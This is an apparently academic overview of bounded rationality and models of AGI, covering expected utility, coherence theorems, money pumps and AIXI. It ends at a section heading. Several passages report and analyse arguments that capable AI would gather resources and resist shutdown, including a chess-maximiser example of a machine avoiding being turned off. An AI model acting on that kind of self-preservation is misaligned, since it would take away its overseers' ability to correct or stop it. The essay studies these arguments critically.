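# Bounded rationality and the choice between human and ideal models of artificial general intelligence

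## Human minds and ideal agents as models of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system able to pursue a wide range of goals in a wide range of settings, at or above human level. Anyone who wants to build such a system, predict its behaviour or judge its reasoning needs a model of general intelligence. One possible model is the human mind, the general intelligence that people know best. Another is the ideal agent of economics and decision theory, which always takes the action with the best expected result. People do not behave like that agent, so the choice of model matters. A third model, between these two, is an agent that does as well as its limits allow.

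The human model is the proposal to build, predict or judge AGI by reference to human cognition. The rational-agent model uses an ideal agent as the reference instead. The phrase "human level" in the definition of AGI favours neither model, because it specifies what the system can achieve but not how it does so. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) note that many AI researchers still aspire to mechanise human-level intelligence, and argue that designers therefore want machines that reason in a human-like way. That inference seems too quick as a claim about the whole field, since a machine might match people at everything by very different means. Besold and Uckelman themselves grant that large parts of AI, such as machine translation, proceed without any model of human thought.

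### Normative standards and descriptive models

A normative standard, such as logic or probability theory, is a rule for how an agent ought to reason or choose. A descriptive model is an account of how an agent actually reasons or chooses, and it is only as good as its fit to the agent's behaviour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses arithmetic to distinguish normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories. The normative standard for adding whole numbers is a short set of axioms due to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. A descriptive theory would cover how people actually add, including their mistakes. Peano's axioms would not explain how a child thinks about addition or help the child get better at it. Good teaching advice has to fit both the standard and the learner, and the entry calls such advice prescriptive theory. The axioms are still useful for descriptive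 work, because a psychologist who studies how people add must first assume that they are trying to add and not, say, to send a message in code.

Much confusion arises because the same theory can be used both to describe how people choose and to set a standard for how they should choose. Economists have long used expected utility theory to describe what people do, while philosophers mostly treat it as a theory of what people should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but this does not settle whether people should follow it. Conversely, a habit is not necessarily good because everyone shares it.

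### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

A is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. The ideal agent takes the action that maximizes this sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates expected utility for a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a dry walk with an umbrella 5, and getting soaked 0. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

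If the dry walk without the umbrella is instead worth 8, the dry walk with it 4 and the soaking 2, the outcomes keep their order but the advice changes. Taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the values as well as their order, which raises the question of where those sizes come from.

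Lotteries are the standard way to measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, so setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 without changing any of her decisions.

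The agent need not be selfish. The traveller might care most about her children's holiday or about a charity, and the numbers would represent those preferences just as well.

### The four axioms

The lottery method assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this assumption from four conditions on preferences alone.

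| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. | An investor can rank any two portfolios, or call them a tie. |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A to the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. | A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. |
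| Continuity | If an option lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. | Bangkok for certain is as good to her as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prize into two options, at the same probability, leaves their order unchanged. | If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying home to one between Bangkok and staying home. |

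An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and an agent that maximises expected utility meets all four. The conditions concern coherence, the consistency of an agent's preferences and beliefs with each other, and do not determine what the agent should want.

The axioms sound mild, but not everyone accepts them. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality does not require an answer. Some object to continuity because most people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. This objection may be weaker than it looks, since the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of death. The encyclopedia's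 entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to expected utility: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. It still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

### Four aims for artificial intelligence

AI researchers have disagreed from the start about whether to model intelligence on human minds or ideal agents. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort researchers' aims into four kinds, based on whether the target is thought or behaviour and whether success is measured against humans or an ideal of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) adopt this scheme in their survey of the field, *(Ir)rationality in AI*.

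Researchers who want a machine to think humanly try to reproduce the steps of human reasoning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to do this with their General Problem Solver, a program from around 1960 that they also used to build theories of human thought. A machine acts humanly if it behaves like a person, whatever process produces the behaviour. The classic test is Alan Turing's from 1950, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's.

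Thinking rationally means drawing correct inferences, an approach that comes from formal logic. It works poorly when a problem is hard to state formally or when the inferences use up the computer's resources. Acting rationally means doing whatever brings about the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when there is uncertainty. Correct inference is one way to do this, but a robot that jerks its arm out of a flame by reflex also acts rationally, without inferring anything.

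The human model covers two distinct aims, acting like a person and thinking like one, since a system can talk like a person but work very differently inside. The rational-agent model aims at acting rationally, because expected utility is a rule about choice, with logic and probability as its tools. This aim has been dominant for most of the field's history. It has a mathematical definition, and engineers can sometimes work back from that definition to a design that provably meets it, which nobody can do for the aim of behaving like a person.

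Besold and Uckelman object to equating rationality with maximising utility. They argue that if utility is the measure of acting well, nobody could act rationally yet unethically, and they would rather call an agent that merely maximises utility "ethical". This objection holds only if utility means moral good. On the usual reading, utility measures preference, and a thief who plans a robbery skilfully may maximise his expected utility without doing anything good. Their broader complaint, that the everyday word "rational" covers more than consistent preferences, is harder to dismiss. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi likewise find no unified definition of a rational agent in AI.

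### Simon's objection

The rule of maximising expected utility is easy to state but very hard to follow. Simon, an economist as well as an AI researcher, made this difficulty the centre of his life's work. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he explained that an agent following the rule would have to specify every possible outcome of every action, attach a definite value to each, rank all those values consistently and know the probabilities. He found no evidence that people do, or can, perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

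People fall short of ideal rationality partly because they lack the knowledge it requires. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, traced his doubts about the textbook account of rational choice to his study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and agreed on the aims of the programme, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split money between upkeep and play supervision. The solution in textbook economics is to shift money from one to the other until the last dollar does equal good in each. The managers could not do this because they had no measure of how much good a dollar did in either place, and each had a different idea of what a playground was for.

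The remaining difficulty is computation. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about thirty million years to finish. Strong chess programs, like human players, examine only a small part of the possibilities.

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates both limits. Suppose someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so the theory requires her to bet as if she knew it. To comply, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

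None of this is unique to humans. In the lecture Simon wrote of "the limited computational powers of men and computers", and even a faster machine still has limits. He called this condition bounded rationality, meaning reasoning and choice by an agent with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The term does not mean irrationality, although usage has varied. The economist Gary Becker called any departure from utility maximisation irrational, and Simon pointed out that the two men were using different words for the same thing. Simon did not at first reject expected utility as the ideal, but he objected that no real agent could live up to it. He proposed that agents often satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that meets a preset level. Later theorists proposed bounded optimality, in which an agent runs the best program that its hardware can run.

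### Three uses of a model

Whether Simon's objection defeats the rational-agent model depends on the model's purpose. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, distinguish AI as engineering, which makes intelligent machines, from AI as an empirical science, which models human intelligence. In the early decades, researchers often confused the two, arguing that a program that solved a task well must be a good account of how people solve it, or vice versa. The debate over AGI risks similar confusion, because a model can serve as a design, a predictor of behaviour or a standard to judge by.

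Simon's objection is strongest when an ideal agent is used as a design, because a design has to run on a real machine. He and three colleagues faced this problem when they worked out a rule for planning a factory's production under uncertain demand. The exact problem required too much computation, so they assumed that all costs were quadratic, which reduced the best rule to a linear formula. The formula was optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. An ideal agent can therefore guide a design without serving as the design itself. The human model is hard to use as a design for a different reason. Besold and Uckelman wrote in 2018 that there was no complete theory of intelligence, nor any model of it that an engineer could implement.

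The economist Milton Friedman defended utility maximisation by arguing that people might behave *as if* they maximised utility, whatever went on in their heads. This approach is appealing for AGI because, if a system is close to ideal, an observer who knows its goals and surroundings can predict what it will do without examining its internal workings. Simon found the theory beautiful but doubted the evidence for it. One of its famous successes is the prediction that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but Becker had shown that many other decision rules, including quite irrational ones, lead to the same result because a higher price changes what people can afford. A correct prediction therefore supports the rational-agent model only where some other model would have predicted something different.

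Ideal rationality remains a valid standard even though nobody meets it, just as Peano's axioms remain valid when people add incorrectly. Choosing the right standard for a particular agent is harder. Reasoning that looks poor beside the ideal may look sensible given the time and effort that better reasoning would have taken. The choice of goal also matters. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models, AI systems trained on large bodies of text, appear irrational because people evaluate them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they pursue those goals badly.

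Arguments that move from one use of a model to another are common and mostly bad. A machine will not necessarily violate the axioms just because people do. Even if the axioms are the right standard, it does not follow that a machine will meet them or that its builders should write them into its code. The best model may well differ by use, as it does for a pocket calculator. Arithmetic is the standard for a calculator's answers and predicts nearly all of them. But a simple eight-digit calculator gives 0.9999999 when it divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3, and predicting this requires knowing about the eight-digit limit. The engineers who built it worked from electronic circuits, drawing little on the axioms of arithmetic and not at all on how children learn to count.

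## What the coherence theorems prove about ideal agents

The results often called coherence theorems are mathematically sound, but they do not prove that highly capable machines will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for an ideal agent. Several writers on AI safety have argued that such machines will, because a clever trader can take money from an agent that breaks the axioms and a highly capable machine would not leave itself open to this. If they are right, the rational-agent model could predict an AGI's behaviour before anyone had built one.

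### The representation theorem

The von Neumann-Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, meaning that it gives the conditions under which numbers can stand for preferences. It applies to an agent with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of outcomes. The theorem takes those probabilities as given, although a later one by Savage derives them from the agent's preferences as well. If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

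Σ L(o) × U(o) > Σ M(o) × U(o)

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of outcome o in the two lotteries.

The proof constructs U from the agent's own preferences. The traveller, who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists for every outcome between the best and the worst. If she is then offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence means she can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery and like the offer just as much. The coin toss is therefore equivalent to a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, which is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance. She would therefore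 give up the coin toss for a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam.

This holds even if she never has the number 3/4 in her head, because the utility function only summarises a pattern of choices. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between. An observer could describe him equally well as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. He may never have thought of a price, and may just have rearranged the budget until he could save no more lives. Similarly, an engineer who opened up a machine that satisfied the axioms might find no utility function stored inside it.

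### Money pumps and Dutch books

Money pumps link the theorem to losing money, which is not part of the theorem itself. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all.

In Yudkowsky's pizza example, an agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, which violates transitivity. It will pay at least one cent to swap its slice for one it prefers, and a trader charges one cent per swap.

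| Swap | Slice the agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds, the agent has the same slice of mushroom pizza and only one cent. Its strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent can lose money even if nobody sets out to cheat it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, repeats the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis between them.

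The equivalent trap for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and pay exactly $1. If the two probabilities added to less than one, a bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from the agent.

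A Dutch book can also expose less obvious errors. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6, and gives a football match a 0.7 probability of being cancelled if it rains. The probability of both should then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the agent sets it at 0.2. A bookmaker sells the agent ten $1 tickets on rain at $0.60 each, and ten $1 tickets on cancellation at $0.70 each, refunding the cancellation tickets if it stays dry. The bookmaker also buys ten $1 tickets on rain and cancellation together from the agent at $0.20 each. The prices are Yudkowsky's, and the agent's results are as follows.

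| Weather and match | Rain tickets | Cancellation tickets | Combined tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −$6 | $0 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

These arguments assume that the agent will buy or sell any number of tickets at its stated price. Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker would do this, partly because a customer who wants to bet may know something the bookmaker does not. He regards the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more of a good to less.

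A money pump also works against agents that violate independence. Yudkowsky adapts one from a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. A player prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss beforehand. A trader sets a switch to the $1 million gamble and announces the coin toss. The player pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the player wins the toss, $1 million for certain is available again, and the player pays another cent to move the switch back.

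### The argument about AI

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro claimed that expected utility can represent any system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. Yudkowsky developed the idea, and others have since extended it into a prediction about advanced AI. It runs in four steps:

1. If an agent does not act like an expected-utility maximiser, some series of trades will leave it worse off for certain by its own standards.
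2. Developers, competitors and AI systems themselves will work to remove such flaws from highly capable AI.
3. Highly capable AI will therefore act as if it maximised expected utility.
4. This tells people something useful about its behaviour, for instance that it will gather resources and resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky's own claim is more cautious. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would *look* coherent to them, because they could not spot its remaining mistakes, just as a beginner at chess cannot spot a grandmaster's. Another machine of equal ability might still spot them.

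### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. He reviewed the results people cite for it and found that none establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | An agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Any link between breaking the axioms and a loss |
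| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

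The main weakness in the coherence argument is its assumption of completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even if it has to pick one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, and no utility function over those options can represent them.

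Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with a money pump against incomplete preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between this and the album, so it may accept the album in exchange. It has no preference between the album and the egg alone either, so it may then trade the album for the egg. It has now lost a dollar for nothing. Unlike the pizza eater, this agent could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences.

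Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg with the dollar will then refuse the egg alone. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can work out its later choices in advance. The policy could require this only if it ruled out one remaining option and left another that the agent liked even less. By transitivity, both would then be worse than what the agent had given up, and an agent that foresaw this would not have made the first trade.

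The policy requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. Offered the album or the egg, an agent that has made no earlier choices may take either, but one that has already turned down the egg plus a dollar must keep the album. An observer who knows only the current options therefore cannot tell which of them the agent may choose. This makes the agent harder to predict than an expected-utility maximiser, but no easier to exploit.

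One critic commenting on the essay objected that all theorems have conditions and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample: if an agent has a fixed price for every swap and nobody can pump it for money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles falls well short of maximising expected utility. The critic in turn accepted that the larger claim needs completeness as an assumption. That agreement matters more for predicting AI than their remaining dispute over whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left out a condition when summarising the mathematics.

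### Continuity and independence

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers an argument for each axiom, but Thornley says the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If AI systems can safely have incomplete preferences, the case for those other axioms weakens too.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) observes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. The agent might be spending its money badly, but it gets a real reduction in risk each time. An AGI that placed infinite disvalue on the suffering of infinitely many people would behave like this. Bales is less convinced than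 Thornley that incomplete preferences are safe. He suspects that the money pump against them works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but he does not argue the point at length.

The case for independence depends on how an agent treats its own plans. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if an agent carries out the plans it makes and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed keeping the first condition and dropping the second, an approach he called resolute choice. A resolute player in the Allais game would pay one cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble and then leave it there, even after the coin landed. This is not a dominated strategy, because the player spent the cent on the plan they wanted.

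An agent could also foresee that it would switch back later and refuse to pay the first cent. It would save its money but end up with a plan that it ranked below another available one. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its earlier plan, because it can require the agent to act against its preferences at the moment of choosing. This is a serious objection to resolute choice as a standard of rationality, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines will choose this way, since an engineer could build one that does so whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

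### Would capable machines remove the flaw?

The second step of the argument assumes that strong pressure to be capable will eliminate exploitable preferences. Bales agrees that there will be pressure, because developers will try to make their systems more competent, the market will favour the better ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. But he doubts that this pressure will remove every exploitable flaw.

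Companies face heavy competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. The board's majority preferences then form a cycle, like the pizza eater's. Evidently this either does companies little harm or brings benefits that make up for it. A board is only loosely comparable to a single machine, but the example shows that an exploitable decision procedure can survive in a competitive environment.

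Removing the flaw may also bring little benefit. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Omohundro's taxi passenger loses money without any such trader, but only because the passenger repeatedly has the chance to make the same three journeys. Coherent preferences do not protect an agent from fraud, threats or people who know the market better, either. A developer with limited resources might improve a trading system more by increasing its knowledge of finance than by making its preferences coherent, and following the axioms closely also takes computation.

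A machine with cyclic preferences might even have reason to keep them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To make the successor coherent, it must drop or reverse at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources on replacing C with A, which its designer considers worse.

Bales therefore proposes a weaker claim, that development will push AGI towards coherence, especially in situations that it often faces or in which others are likely to exploit it. This claim is much easier to believe, but it isn't proven, because how coherent AGI becomes depends on advantages and disadvantages that no theorem specifies.

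### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if all these objections failed and AGI did maximise expected utility, people could not infer from this what it would do, according to *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Katja Grace illustrates his reasoning in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) with a creature that twitches on the ground. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises expected utility. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so a machine could satisfy the axioms without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense.

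This treatment explains away even the money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny for each of three swaps, from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to the apple. Perhaps it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. In Grace's human example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, but the airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted a holiday.

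Thornley argues that some agents cannot count as expected-utility maximisers, while Shah objects that any behaviour can. The two claims are compatible because their utility functions cover different things. Thornley considers an agent's preferences over a given set of lotteries, such as those over eggs and albums, and a gap in those preferences rules out a utility function over that set. Shah considers only observed behaviour and lets the utility function cover entire histories of the world. The axioms exclude a good deal of behaviour if outcomes are slices of pizza, but none if outcomes are complete histories. However, a narrow list of outcomes can make sensible agents look incoherent, as it would the traveller returning from Paris. The theorem has no predictive content until someone decides what an agent's outcomes are, and the axioms do not settle that choice.

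In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that no behaviour is logically incompatible with coherence. She replies that forecasting AI requires knowing which behaviour is likely, and that pressure towards coherence could change the odds without ruling anything out.

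Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily talking. The other is stuck because one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles their disagreement. In the same way, an observer could always invent a utility function for an agent whose preferences really conflict, but the conflict would still give the agent a reason to change.

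Grace also imagines a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and has lost the morning classes that the upgrade was for. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wanted good gym access and low costs, and weighed them differently each time, both the assistant and its developers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

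She expects such repairs to produce agents that resemble the originals but waste less. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to perform an exact series of twitches. Because it no longer works against itself, it will pursue its existing aims more effectively, as a company does when it stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans. Grace concludes that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour.

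This argument is plausible and answers Shah's objection in the form that matters for forecasting, but it is not a theorem. Grace says she does not know how strong the force is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers may be able to revise a machine much faster. She is also unsure whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. And the force acts only on an agent that already has something like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* attaches the same condition to the argument.

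There may be a more direct argument for expecting goal-directed AI. Developers already train AI systems to achieve results, for example by rewarding a model whenever an automatic check confirms its answer. This training could produce goal-directed systems whether or not anyone would ever exploit an incoherent one. Thornley's critic similarly holds that there are good arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but that they do not come from the coherence theorems.

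### What a proof can say about a future machine

A theorem applies to a machine only if the machine meets its conditions, which has to be tested empirically. Suppose engineers test a future system on ten goods. They can offer it all 45 pairs and search all 120 groups of three for cycles. One stable cycle would show that no utility function over those goods fits its choices. If they find none, they still haven't tested its preferences over lotteries, of which there are infinitely many. To tell whether the system is indifferent between two goods or has a preferential gap, they must also improve one of the goods slightly and test again.

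Useful predictions also require some knowledge of the machine's goals. Bales gives the example of a utility function that adds one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on the number of games or on when and where they take place. Given this function and some facts about the machine's situation, an analyst could reasonably expect it to seek more computers and avoid being turned off. But this prediction depends mostly on the assumed chess goal, and whether a machine would have that goal depends on how it was trained.

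The proofs limit what anyone can build. A machine that has cyclic preferences over three goods and pays a fee for every swap it prefers will lose money when a trader leads it around the cycle, regardless of how it is built.

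## Theory of agents with limited computation

The coherence theorems describe what an agent chooses but don't account for the computation needed to choose it. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still think for a million years before each trade. Real machines have limited time and energy, so theorists have tried to work out how far the ideal agent exceeds what any possible computer could do and what should replace it.

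### The ideal agent as an equation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which he first proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the whole agent fits on one line:

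aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each max and Σ contain what that operation ranges over. The last sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k and m | The current cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| a, o and r | An action, an observation and a reward, with the cycle as subscript |
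| U | A universal computer, which can run any program |
| q | A program that might be generating the observations and rewards, and so a hypothesis about the environment |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of that hypothesis, which halves with every extra bit |
| max and arg max | The highest value available, and the action that achieves it |

The equation is easiest to read from the right. AIXI keeps every program that fits its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. Suppose also that the left button gives a reward of 1 only under the shorter program, and the right button gives a reward of 5 only under the longer one. The expected rewards are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the right, so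 AIXI presses the right button. When more cycles remain, it plans through the last one, alternating between choosing its own best action and taking a weighted average over the environment's possible responses.

This model combines expected utility with a rule that supplies the probabilities. The rule, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, removes the usual assumption that the agent is given the probability of each outcome.

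Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he also shows that no agent can do well in every environment. In his example, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The environment determines which action leads where, and the agent can't know this before it acts, so any action it chooses leads to hell in some environment.

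Hutter could still prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But this does not set AIXI apart, because Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every agent is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments. They also proved that a bad choice of the universal computer U can make AIXI behave terribly. AIXI is therefore ideal only relative to a starting set of beliefs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind still treat this theory as the endpoint of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

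### Why nobody can run it

The last sum in the equation covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will produce the required output and which will run forever, so AIXI is incomputable. A program can still approximate some incomputable quantities by printing successive estimates that converge on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal agent should be at least approximable in this way, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

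A computer cannot even approximate AIXI in its standard form, with an infinite lifetime. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values draw closer together, but no finite computation can show that the values are equal. The other is that the standard definition of value assumes that the agent's interaction with the environment continues forever, which no finite computation can confirm. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by defining value one step at a time. A computer can then approximate the agent, but nobody can tell from the estimates when they are good enough.

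Hutter's own remedy is AIXItl, which competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, AIXItl checks every string of a set length to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and states the reward it expects.
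4. AIXItl takes the action with the highest stated reward, observes the result and begins the next cycle.

AIXItl does at least as well, measured by provable claims about reward, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Its computing time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l. A length limit of 100 bits fits only about twelve characters of text, yet it allows around 10³⁰ programs. If each ran for a microsecond, one cycle could take 40 million billion years. The initial search for proofs takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl may also miss a program that acts well but has no short enough proof.

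Hutter acknowledges all this and replies that he has reduced the problem of AI to a problem of computation. That is a real theoretical achievement, but it leaves nearly all the work of building an AI still to be done. Leaving out the limits on computation also makes AIXI less useful for predicting what a real AGI could do. AIXI would need very little information to read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used code, because the rule for breaking it is short. Following that rule requires finding the prime factors of a huge number, which takes an impractical amount of time, but AIXI's equation does not account for computation time. Anyone who used AIXI to predict a real AGI would therefore expect the AGI to break such codes easily.

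### Satisficing as a procedure

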